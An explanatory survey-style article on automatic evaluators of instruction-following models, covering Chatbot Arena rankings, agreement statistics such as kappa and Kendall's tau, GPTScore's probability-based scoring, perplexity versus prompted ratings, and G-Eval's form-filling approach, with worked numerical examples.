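# GPTScore, AlpacaEval and other automatic evaluators as alternatives to human judging of instruction-following models

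## Human judging of open-ended answers and how agreement with it is measured

An instruction-following model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to carry out requests written in ordinary language. A user might ask for a business plan, a poem or an explanation of the bond market. Developers need to know whether a new version answers better than the last one, and for a long time the only trusted way to find out was to ask people. Since 2023, researchers have built evaluators that use a language model instead. An evaluator here means the whole scoring method, which consists of a judge model (the language model that reads the answers), the prompt, the output format and the rule that turns the output into a score. Anyone who proposes an evaluator has to show that its scores match human ones, which takes some care because human judgements and the statistics for measuring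 agreement both come in several forms.

Unlike a sum, a request such as "How do you make a good campfire?" has no single right answer. A good answer may focus on the wood, the site or the kindling, in forty words or four hundred. In their survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the same observation about news summaries, which should be faithful, coherent and fluent but can be so in many ways. Because there is no answer key, somebody has to read the text and judge it.

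### Ratings, pairwise votes and the Arena ranking

Judges can record their opinion as a rating, which scores a single answer on its own. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues asked crowd workers five multiple-choice questions about each answer, on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, with every option worth between one and five points. Ratings show how far a model falls short of a perfect score, and on which criteria. But people use scales differently, so one worker may give a 4 to an answer that another would give a 3.

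A pairwise comparison does not use a rating scale. The judge sees two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The vote does not record why the judge preferred that answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about smelly gym shoes, with one two-sentence answer and another that goes through a long list of remedies. A reader in a hurry may choose the short answer, while a thorough reader may choose the long one.

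The largest collection of such votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that began gathering them in April 2023. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. The designers chose pairwise votes because they saw no way to hold thousands of strangers to one grading scale. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above three million. The platform, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, now sells evaluations, and every major lab uses it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Most studies of automatic evaluators use its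 ranking as the human reference. That reference has shifted a little because voters' standards have risen over time, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues.

Votes on pairs do not make a ranking by themselves, because each model meets only some of the others and meets them unequally often. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every system one number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of system A beating system B depends only on the difference between their strengths a and b:

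P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a strength difference of 0.405 gives the stronger one a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Differences add, so odds multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the predicted odds that A beats C are 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance, even if nobody has compared A with C. Fitting means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena shows closely matched pairs more often than others to reduce the number of votes needed, then weights each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of appearing so that this choice does not bias the result.

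Arena had earlier used Elo ratings, as chess does, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry strengths because they are better for statistical estimation. They also attach confidence intervals, and a model drops one place only for each rival whose whole interval lies above its own. The published scores still look like chess ratings, where by convention a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. In the week to 22 November 2026, the top two models, both versions of Google's Gemini 4, scored 1527 and 1520. A seven-point lead means a 51% chance of winning a vote, and IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's weekly report on the leaderboard, treats the gap as within the confidence interval.

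### Why word overlap is a poor substitute

Automatic scoring of text is much older than language-model judges. BLEU, which came from machine translation, counts how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a prewritten reference text, and penalizes texts that are too short. ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the text. BERTScore replaces exact matches with embeddings, lists of numbers from a language model that are close together for words used in similar ways. All three need a reference, and open-ended instructions have too many good answers for a few references to cover. Zhang and colleagues point out that if an instruction asks for a weekend activity and the reference proposes sport, a good suggestion of dinner with friends scores very low on ROUGE and BERTScore.

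The measurements mostly support this. For answers from conversational data-analysis agents, *Lexara-RF* (2026) reports correlations with human judgement of 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) scored five small models on 11,528 open-ended Reddit questions against the replies that people had posted. The BERTScore values were high, at 85 to 87%, but fell by only one to three points when each question was paired with an answer to a different question. BLEU and ROUGE separated real answers from mismatched ones but hardly separated the models from each other.

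*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives serious evidence that counting word overlap works better than its reputation suggests, provided that a strong model first writes good reference answers, a step that already involves much of the judging. The study took about 900 instructions from Chatbot Arena, had strong language models write five references for each, and found that voters chose the answer with the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matches the voters' choice 65.1% of the time. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU's agreement with voters fell to 60.9%. On mathematics and reasoning, BLEU did badly even with references from a strong model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because equivalent expressions can look quite different.

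### What people cost, and four ways to ask a model instead

Human judging is slow and expensive. AlpacaEval's developers, whose evaluator compares a model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model, paid crowd workers about $300 for 1,000 annotations. GPT-4 did the same work for $13.60 and took 24 minutes, compared with about ten hours of worker time. Zhang and colleagues paid a worker 38 cents, before platform charges, to rate one answer on their five criteria. Such sums are manageable for a single paper but not for a team that wants to test a new version of its model every day.

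An evaluator can get a verdict from a judge model in four main ways. It can measure the probability the judge model assigns to the text as a response to the instruction, as GPTScore does. It can have the judge model write a rating, say from 1 to 10. It can show the judge model two answers and ask which is better. Or it can split the instruction into a checklist of requirements and ask a yes-or-no question about each.

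### Agreement on single verdicts

*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) calls the testing of an evaluator against people "meta-evaluation". Meta-evaluation measures agreement at two levels. Item-level agreement is how often the evaluator and people give the same verdict on the same answer or pair of answers. System-level agreement is how closely the evaluator's ranking of whole models matches a human ranking. An evaluator's agreement with people can differ greatly between the two levels.

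The simplest item-level measure of agreement is the percentage of matching verdicts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, define it as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one from each group being compared, agree on a randomly chosen question. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models to 80 two-part questions, and had GPT-4 do the same. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These much-quoted figures exclude every comparison in which either judge called a tie. With ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%. Part of the drop occurs because chance agreement is 33% with three options and 50% with two. The rest comes from disagreement over when two answers are close enough to call a tie.

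Ties can affect measured agreement even more. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, a 2026 paper on generating research ideas, people and GPT-5.6 Sol compared the same proposals. They avoided outright contradiction in 90.0% of comparisons but gave exactly the same verdict in only 63.7%, and either figure could be reported as "agreement with humans".

Where several people have judged each item, researchers usually take the majority verdict as the label and report accuracy, the share of items on which the evaluator matches it. Percentages of either kind have a common flaw: they give credit for luck. Cohen's kappa removes it. Write p for the observed agreement and c for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Then

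kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose an evaluator matches people on 65% of two-way choices, and both sides pick the first answer half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30. Lopsided labels widen the gap between raw agreement and kappa. If both judges pass nine answers in ten, they agree by chance 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Agreement was higher in a real case, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), in which people and a judge model marked whether an answer broke a given rule. They agreed on 86.7% of cases, for a kappa of 0.71, while pairs of people agreed on 88.9%, for a kappa of 0.76.

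Ratings on a scale need a measure that treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, and this is usually a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how close the two sets of scores are to lying on a straight line, and Spearman's does the same after replacing each score with its rank. A constant offset doesn't affect a correlation, so an evaluator that always scores exactly one point below the human rating has a correlation of 1 even though it never gives the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judge models and found that 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also came close enough to human levels of kappa.

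Fu and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring correlation with human judgments. Sample-level correlation compares the different systems' outputs for each source text and then averages over the texts, while dataset-level correlation pools all the outputs. Pooling gives an evaluator credit for recognizing that some questions draw poor answers from every system, which may be worth knowing but doesn't help in choosing between systems.

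### Agreement on rankings

For rankings the two standard measures are Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau, and both run from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Take four systems that people rank 1, 2, 3, 4, and an evaluator that swaps the middle two. Spearman's formula uses the differences d between the two ranks of each system:

Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here the differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of systems. Four systems make six pairs, of which five are in the same order in both rankings and one is not, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Because the two measures can give different values for the same rankings, a Spearman value from one study cannot be compared directly with a tau from another.

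The number of systems also affects the correlation. With nine systems, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise identical ranking gives a Spearman correlation of 0.98 and a tau of 0.94. AlpacaEval's developers warn that the correlations in their table of evaluators are not very reliable because they were computed on nine models. The spread in quality among the models matters as well, although the formulas don't show it. Any sensible evaluator can rank a strong model above a weak one, so including many weak models makes a high correlation easy to get.

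### Why the two levels come apart

An evaluator can be mediocre on single answers and still rank models well. Some arithmetic shows how. A model's win rate is the share of instructions on which its answer beats the baseline model's. Let the true win rate, the one people would give, be w, and let the evaluator reverse 35% of the human verdicts at random. It keeps 65% of the model's wins and turns 35% of its losses into wins, so the measured win rate is

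0.65 × w + 0.35 × (1 − w) = 0.35 + 0.30 × w

A model with a true win rate of 60% gets a measured win rate of 53%, one at 90% gets 62%, and one at 50% stays at 50%. Each model's distance from 50% shrinks to 30% of its true size, as do the gaps between models, but their order doesn't change. This factor of 0.30 is also the evaluator's kappa when choices are balanced, as in the earlier example. With enough instructions, the ranking would be correct even though more than a third of the verdicts are wrong.

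If noise in the judgments shrinks a true ten-point lead to a measured lead of three, ranking two models reliably takes more instructions. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 805). The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points if their errors are independent. That is small relative to a ten-point lead, but with a three-point lead the weaker model would get the higher win rate roughly one time in nine. Recovering the precision lost to noise would take about eleven times as many instructions, because the gap has shrunk to 0.3 of its true size and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap.

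The argument also holds only if the errors affect all models equally. Suppose the evaluator favours long answers, and the 60% model writes tersely while the 50% model writes at length. Let the evaluator overturn 35% of the terse model's wins and 15% of its losses, but 15% of the wordy model's wins and 35% of its losses. The terse model now measures 45% and the wordy one 60%, which reverses their order, even though this evaluator agrees with people on about 74% of items, compared with 65% for the evaluator with purely random errors. Adding more instructions would only make the wrong answer more certain. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that when scores have two levels, the models' ranking can be identified if the judge model's behaviour stays constant across the models it scores. With three or more levels, constant behaviour is not enough.

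In published data, averaging ratings usually improves agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of individual answers correlated at 0.66 and 0.56 with those of two groups of crowd workers. When they averaged the ratings over each set of instructions, the correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations between 0.14 and 0.60 for single pieces of behaviour and much higher correlations for the 25 models' averages, except on deference, where agreement stayed poor. Agreement also depends on how much the models being compared differ in quality. In the data of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of comparisons between evenly matched models and on nearly all comparisons when one model was far better.

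Han and Kim (2026) ran a stricter test, published in November 2026 as *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They had five current judge models decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, each in both orders, and measured agreement with the human votes on those same comparisons, both on individual items and in the resulting model rankings. They had preregistered the prediction that item-level agreement would be low but the rankings nearly right, with a median tau above 0.8. Item-level agreement was low, as predicted, but the median tau was 0.67.

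| Judge model | Kappa with the human vote | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairs of models in a different order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas understate how well the judge models agree with people. Han and Kim kept only comparisons in which the voter had picked a side, so every tie called by a judge model, 12 to 22% of cases, counted as a disagreement. Each human label is also a single visitor's vote, which is partly a matter of chance. The first two rows still show the effect of averaging, since judge models with a kappa of about 0.3 produced a nearly correct ranking. Those two judge models were also more consistent than the voters. For 22 of the 23 pairs of models with a clear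 human preference, 25 of their verdicts were enough to reproduce its direction reliably, while eight of the 23 pairs needed 50 or more human votes.

GPT-6 Luna, the other case, failed to settle on the human preference for 16 of those 23 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Its verdicts strongly favoured Anthropic's models, and averaging does not remove that kind of error. The ranking alone would not have revealed this bias, because nine models are too few for a rank correlation to distinguish a biased evaluator from a noisy one. When Han and Kim simulated judges with the same rates of ties and errors but with the errors scattered at random, all five observed taus fell within the range that the simulation produced.

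### The leave-one-out baseline

An agreement of 65% or 70% means little until one knows how well people agree with each other. Comparing an evaluator's agreement with a majority vote to the agreement between pairs of people favors the evaluator. Suppose that on every item each annotator independently has a 75% chance of picking the generally preferred answer. Two annotators then agree on 62.5% of items. The majority of three annotators picks the preferred answer 84% of the time, because individual errors partly cancel, and a fourth annotator agrees with that majority on 67% of items. An evaluator exactly as good as one annotator would also score 67% against the majority, so it would wrongly appear better than a person if compared with the 62.5% for pairs.

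The leave-one-out baseline removes this advantage by giving people the same target. AlpacaEval collected four human verdicts on each of about 650 instructions. The baseline compares each annotator's verdict with the majority of the other three and averages the results. The evaluator is scored the same way. People score 65.7% on this test, so an evaluator in the high sixties, such as AlpacaEval's own, is about as close to the majority as a single crowd worker. No evaluator should be expected to reach 100%. In the invented example, even one that always picked the generally preferred answer would match the majority of three only 84% of the time.

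The same reasoning makes the result in the study by Zheng and colleagues somewhat less impressive. GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The targets did match, since both figures compare single verdicts. But an evaluator that always chose the preferred answer in the example would agree with a single annotator 75% of the time, while two annotators would agree with each other only 62.5% of the time. An evaluator can therefore exceed the human figure by being more consistent than the annotators, without judging any better.

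*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can change a comparison between judge models and people. It re-examines three published studies of judge models in software engineering, measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles ordered ratings and any number of raters. In one study, nine students had rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. The judge model, Mistral Large, reached 0.28 against the students' median rating, while the students reached 0.23 with one another, so the model appeared to do better than people. But a held-out student scored against the median of the other eight reached 0.40. With only 124 items, the gap between 0.28 and 0.40 is not statistically significant, but the results no longer support the claim that the model is a better judge than people.

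Even with a matched target, comparing judge models with humans only on items where people disagree can mislead. Selecting items because certain raters disagreed on them guarantees that those raters look bad, and any rater not used in the selection, human or model, looks good by comparison. Judge models often seem to do well on such items. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the held-out human by 0.43 in both programming languages tested. But when He et al. put a human rater in the model's place and used the remaining two raters' disagreement to decide which summaries counted as disputed, that human led by 0.48 in one language and 0.39 in the other.

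## GPTScore and scoring a text by its probability

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It can also compute the probability of each token in a text somebody else has written, given the tokens before it. GPTScore turns these probabilities into a score, so the judge model usually doesn't have to generate a verdict. It assumes that a good text is one the judge model would have been likely to generate, given the same instruction.

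Scoring a text by its probability is an older idea than ChatGPT. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) pointed out that metrics such as BERTScore use a language model's internal features but ignore its word predictions, even though the model was trained to predict words. BARTScore uses the predictions of its judge model, BART, a fairly small model that reads one text and writes another. It scores text y given text x as a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of y's tokens. A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, so it is zero for a token that was certain and more negative the less likely the token was.

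BARTScore measures different qualities depending on which texts are used as x and y. The probability of a summary given its source article measures faithfulness. The probability of a human-written reference given the summary measures coverage, because a summary that contains the key facts makes the reference easier to predict. The evaluator can also use the probability of the summary given the reference, or average the two reference-based scores. BARTScore beat the best earlier metrics in 16 of 22 test settings, but these four options can distinguish only a few qualities. Yuan and colleagues used the same article-to-summary probability for coherence, fluency and factual accuracy, so a well-written summary that contains a false claim gets the same score for all three.

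Training BART further on news summaries and then on paraphrases improved the score, and so did inserting short phrases. Adding "such as" to the translated text raised the correlation with human judgement by three points for German-English translation, a large gain for a phrase unrelated to translation quality.

### From template to score

Fu and colleagues released GPTScore in February 2023, and the NAACL conference published it in 2024. GPTScore calculates scores the same way as BARTScore but describes the criterion in a written instruction. Because larger models can follow such instructions, a user can score a new quality by describing it, without human labels or further training.

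To score a summary for fluency, the evaluator starts from a template that combines a description of the task with a definition of the quality. For fluency the template reads "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text". The source article comes next, as context, and then "Tl;dr", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", which often introduces a summary. The evaluator appends the summary it is testing and runs the judge model once over the whole sequence. It keeps only the log-probabilities of the summary's own tokens, each of which depends on everything before it, and adds them up:

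GPTScore = w₁ log p(h₁ | T) + w₂ log p(h₂ | T, h₁) + … + wₘ log p(hₘ | T, h₁ … hₘ₋₁)

Here h₁ to hₘ are the tokens of the text, T is the filled-in template and the w's are weights. To score coherence instead, the user changes "fluent and grammatical" to "coherent" and runs the model again. The user can also put a few worked examples at the start of the prompt. Fu and colleagues weight all tokens equally. Yuan and colleagues had already tried skipping common function words and giving rare words more weight, but neither method beat equal weights.

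Even with equal weights, the score can be a sum, if every weight is 1, or an average, if every weight is 1/m. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes BARTScore as an average, while the GPTScore formula has the form of a sum. The choice can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.92 and −0.22, which add up to −1.83 and average −0.61. Appending two easily predicted tokens with a probability of 0.9 each makes the answer score worse by the sum, which falls to −2.04, but better by the average, which rises to −0.41.

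If a text's score is the sum of its token log-probabilities, extra words can only lower it, because no log-probability is above zero. Averaging them instead lets predictable padding raise the score. These flaws do limited harm when comparing translations of one sentence, which are all about the same length, but an assistant's answers can differ in length by a factor of ten. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 50-token answer sums to −25 and a 500-token answer to −250, and no plausible difference in quality would close that gap.

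### Results on summaries, translations and data descriptions

Fu and colleagues tried 19 judge models from the GPT-3, GPT-2, OPT and FLAN-T5 families, ranging from 80 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They covered four tasks: summarization, translation, replying in a dialogue, and turning a table of data into a sentence. They list 22 criteria and 37 datasets, but they count every pairing of a collection with a criterion as a dataset, and there are only nine collections. Their published code has separate switches for the instruction and the worked examples, which gives the study's three conditions: no instruction, instruction alone, and instruction with examples.

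The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The first four rows come from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries rated by both experts and crowd workers. The last row comes from a similar collection called REALSumm. The GPTScore columns are averages over the judge models.

| Criterion | BARTScore | BARTScore trained on news summaries | The same, plus paraphrases | GPTScore, no instruction | GPTScore, instruction |
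|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 29.7 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 38.0 | 40.2 |
| Consistency | 30.8 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 41.4 |
| Fluency | 24.6 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 37.2 |
| Relevance | 28.9 | 35.9 | 33.9 | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| Coverage (REALSumm) | 43.1 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 37.4 | 39.8 |

GPTScore beats plain BARTScore on all four SummEval criteria, but most of the gain appears even without an instruction. On coherence, changing the judge model and format adds 8.3 points, and the instruction adds another 2.2. BARTScore with further training on CNN/Daily Mail news summaries beats the average GPTScore on every criterion except consistency, though it had an advantage because SummEval takes its articles from the same collection. Some GPTScore judge models also did better than the average. With an instruction, a GPT-3 model with only 1.3 billion parameters reached 45.2 on coherence.

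Coverage is the exception, because the word-overlap metric ROUGE-1 scored 46.4 there, above every figure in the table. The human label for coverage records how many of the reference's facts a summary contains, and shared words are a decent proxy for that. On a third collection of news summaries, Newsroom, the average score for coherence was 71.5 with or without the instruction, and plain BARTScore already reached 70.3.

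Worked examples helped more with style than with content. In translation, adding examples to the instruction raised the average correlation for fluency from 11.1 to 16.0, which is still poor. For restaurant descriptions generated from data, the correlation for naturalness rose from 29.8 to 33.2, while the correlation for informativeness stayed at about 40. A single example could make a small judge model perform worse, and the gains on translation accuracy mostly levelled off after four examples.

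### Dialogue, and a template that scores the word "Yes"

The dialogue results matter most for instruction-following models, because a chat reply is the nearest of the four tasks to an assistant's answer. They are also the strangest. Fu and colleagues used 124 conversations that people had judged both as wholes and reply by reply. On whole conversations, text-davinci-001, a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, had an average correlation of 54.3. Its successor text-davinci-003, which has the same size but had gone through tuning on human feedback, managed 13.5, and on two of the ten criteria its correlation was negative. On single replies the gap was much smaller, 38.3 against 32.8. (The prose of the paper swaps the two gaps; the figures here follow its table.)

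Tuning on human feedback did not damage the scores on every task. On summaries, text-davinci-003 did better than text-davinci-001, and Fu and colleagues leave the reason for the contrast open. Part of the reason may be that the dialogue template works differently from the others. It contains a question, such as whether the AI's responses are interesting, followed by the options yes and no and the conversation, and ends with "Answer: Yes." The scored text is the word "Yes", and the reply is part of the context. If a tuned model gives "Yes" a probability close to 1 for nearly every conversation, the ranking would depend on tiny differences. That is a guess, but it would explain why the damage appears in dialogue and not in summarization.

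So GPTScore contains two methods under one name. Bayes' rule helps to show how they are related. If a judge model's probabilities were fully consistent with each other, then

log p(text | article, request for fluency) = log p(text | article) + log p(request for fluency | text, article) − log p(request for fluency | article)

The last term is the same for every summary of an article, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The middle term is the judgement the user wants, namely how much the text looks like a response to a request for fluent writing. The first term is how probable the text was anyway, and it can easily outweigh the middle one. Suppose one summary has a 90% chance of being a response to such a request and another has a 10% chance. Their middle terms then differ by 2.2 (the logarithm of 9), while a single surname with a probability of 0.01 lowers the first term by 4.6.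 Real judge models do not follow the rule exactly across different prompts, but these sizes fit the finding that instructions shifted the summary correlations by only a point or two.

The yes-or-no template estimates the middle term directly. G-Eval, a later evaluator, does something similar with the probabilities of ratings from 1 to 5.

Changing the wording matters more when the score depends on one word. With a GPT-3 model of 6.7 billion parameters, the correlation for "interesting" was 30.8. When Fu and colleagues changed the question to ask for an interesting response "that is specific and engaging", it rose to 48.6, close to the largest model's 50.1 with the plain question. They added the extra qualities in order of how closely human scores for each correlated with human scores for interest. A user without human scores would have to guess which words to add.

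### Is good text probable text?

The assumption that better text is more probable works best for mistakes of form. Any competent language model assigns a very low probability to the token where a verb ending is wrong or a sentence stops halfway. The assumption works less well for bland answers. "That depends on your needs and preferences" is a likely reply to almost any request for advice. It can score higher than a useful recommendation that names a particular shop, price and street, because the recommendation contains many tokens that no model could have predicted.

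One fix is to measure how much a text's probability changes instead of how high it is. Gao and colleagues describe two evaluators that do this. FFLM scores faithfulness by how probabilities change when the judge model gets more information, since consistent information should make a faithful text more likely. DeltaScore deliberately alters a story and measures how much its probability changes. In an invented example, a bland answer has an average log-probability per token of −0.4 with the user's question in view and −0.5 without it, while a specific answer averages −0.9 with the question and −2.4 without. The bland answer is more probable, but the question raises its average by only 0.1, compared with 1.5 for the specific answer, so measuring the change favors the specific answer.

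Scoring by probability can also penalize good answers that are unusual. A weak model may assign a higher probability to Sydney than to Canberra as the capital of Australia, so the wrong answer scores higher. In creative work, people often like surprise, and the most predictable last line of a poem tends to be a cliché. The problem grows when the model under test is better than the judge model, because the stronger model's score drops wherever it writes something the judge model would not have written, whether that is a mistake or an improvement. Developers testing a new model face this problem if they can only use older models as judges.

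Evaluators of this kind can also miss obvious errors. Gao and colleagues cite stress tests in which common mistakes were planted in texts and each metric missed some kinds of them. They also cite a study in which metrics based on language models showed more social bias than the older word-matching ones.

### Perplexity against prompting

Despite all this, probability does surprisingly well compared with asking a model for a rating. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, using eight collections of human ratings that covered 34 criteria in total. They measured probability as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability, so a lower perplexity means the tokens are more probable on average. In the earlier example, the three-token answer has a perplexity of 1.84 and the padded one 1.50. The researchers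 gave the judge model only the task, with no definition of quality, so this tests probability scoring without GPTScore's instructions.

They compared it with three increasingly detailed prompts for a rating from 1 to 5. The first just mentioned quality, the second named a criterion, and the third gave a full rubric describing what deserves each score. They generated 20 ratings per answer and averaged them. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human ratings for five of the collections.

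| Collection | What people rated | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Named criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK | Answers to knowledge and problem-solving tasks | 0.448 | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.408 | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| InstruSum | News summaries written to specific instructions | 0.160 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| ROSCOE | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.159 | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
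| Topical-Chat | Conversations | 0.189 | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |

FLASK is the closest of these to ordinary use of an assistant, and perplexity came out ahead on it. But Murugadoss and colleagues warn that the average mixes very different criteria and may be high because of the ones that concern the text itself. For harmlessness, one of these criteria, perplexity had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with human ratings. They suggest this is because safety training makes harmful text improbable, but a perfect correlation looks more like the result of having very few rated answers. With only two answers, Pearson's correlation is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie.

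The same number affects the main comparison, in which perplexity reached 0.51 and prompting 0.44 on criteria about how the content reads. Without harmlessness, the other six criteria listed in that group average 0.47 for perplexity and between 0.42 and 0.45 for the three prompts. Most of that small lead comes from readability, where perplexity reached 0.73 and no prompt got past 0.34. Perplexity also did better on fluency, at 0.43 against 0.31. Prompting was clearly better on naturalness, meaning how much a reply sounds like a person.

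Perplexity is nearly useless for measuring groundedness, which is whether a reply draws on the facts it was supposed to use. The four open models had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11 on this criterion, while a prompted GPT-4 Turbo reached about 0.36. This fits the account above, since a fluent reply that ignores the facts contains few improbable words.

Whether perplexity or a written rating works better also depends on the strength of the judge model. Mistral, a small open model, and Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade text, both did better by perplexity than with any rating prompt. Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, scored 0.37 with a rubric and 0.30 by perplexity. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.41 even with the generic prompt, higher than any open model in the study scored by perplexity. A weak model's perplexity seems to pick out clean prose even when the model can't yet rate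 it sensibly. Today's judge models are far stronger than any of these, which should favour ratings further, at least on criteria that require understanding the task.

### What this means for judging instruction following

In three of GPTScore's four tasks, the context largely determines what a good output must contain. A translation has to match the original sentence, and a summary has to match the article. Few outputs fit, so an output's probability given the context is informative. Many outputs fit an open-ended request, however, and their relative probabilities mostly reflect how common similar answers are in the judge model's training text. Fu and colleagues did not test GPTScore on general assistant answers, so its correlations are weak evidence of how it would rank instruction-following models.

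Explicit constraints are an even worse fit. If a user asks for exactly three sentences and the answer has four, the violation shows up mainly at one token, where the fourth sentence begins. If that token has a probability of 0.01, it lowers the average log-probability of a 100-token answer by less than 0.05, even though the answer has failed the user's request. The rest of the unwanted sentence may be quite predictable. No method in the 2024 comparison had a correlation above 0.163 in the InstruSum row, which suggests that such requests were hard for all of them.

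GPTScore can also be impractical with closed models. It needs the log-probability of every token in a text that the judge model did not write, and Gao and colleagues note that developers of closed models often don't release these numbers. Murugadoss and colleagues give no perplexity figures for either of the GPT models they tested. Where the log-probabilities are available, as with open-weight models, GPTScore needs only one pass through the judge model per text, with no sampling and no written verdict to interpret. Ratings and pairwise verdicts take more computation, but any judge model can supply them because they are ordinary text.

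## G-Eval, MT-Bench and judges that write out a verdict

If a judge model follows instructions well, asking it for a mark out of five and reading the reply is simpler than adding up token probabilities. Two evaluators from 2023 did much to make this the usual approach. G-Eval came out of research on summaries and short dialogue replies, while the team behind Chatbot Arena designed MT-Bench for chat assistants.

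### How G-Eval fills in a form

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) builds the prompt in stages. To rate the coherence of a news summary, the user first tells the judge model that it will see one summary of an article and must rate it on one criterion. The user then defines coherence and its scale from 1 to 5, explaining that sentences should build on each other and not just pile up related facts.

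The judge model then writes the text under the next heading, "Evaluation Steps". For coherence it wrote three steps: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. It writes the steps once for each criterion, before seeing any summary, and the evaluator reuses them every time. Liu and colleagues call the steps a chain of thought, though that term usually means reasoning about the case at hand, and these steps are more like a marking guide.

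Finally, the evaluator adds the article, the summary, and a form with the instruction to give scores only and one blank, labeled "Coherence:". The judge model fills in the blank with a number.

### Turning probabilities into a finer rating

Whole-number ratings have two weaknesses. One number tends to dominate, often 3 on a five-point scale, and judge models mostly write whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals. Many summaries therefore get identical ratings, and the evaluator can't rank them. G-Eval gets around this by using the probability p that the judge model gives to each possible rating:

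score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose the judge model gives a summary a 20% chance of a 3, a 50% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5. The weighted score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. For a second summary the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the score is 3.7. The most probable rating is 4 in both cases, so plain ratings would tie. The weighted scores differ because the judge model assigned a higher probability to a 5 for the first summary and to a 3 for the second.

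GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each rating 20 times and used the share of replies with each score to estimate them. With 20 replies, the 4.1 in the example has a standard error of about 0.16, so a difference of a tenth of a point between two summaries could easily be due to chance.

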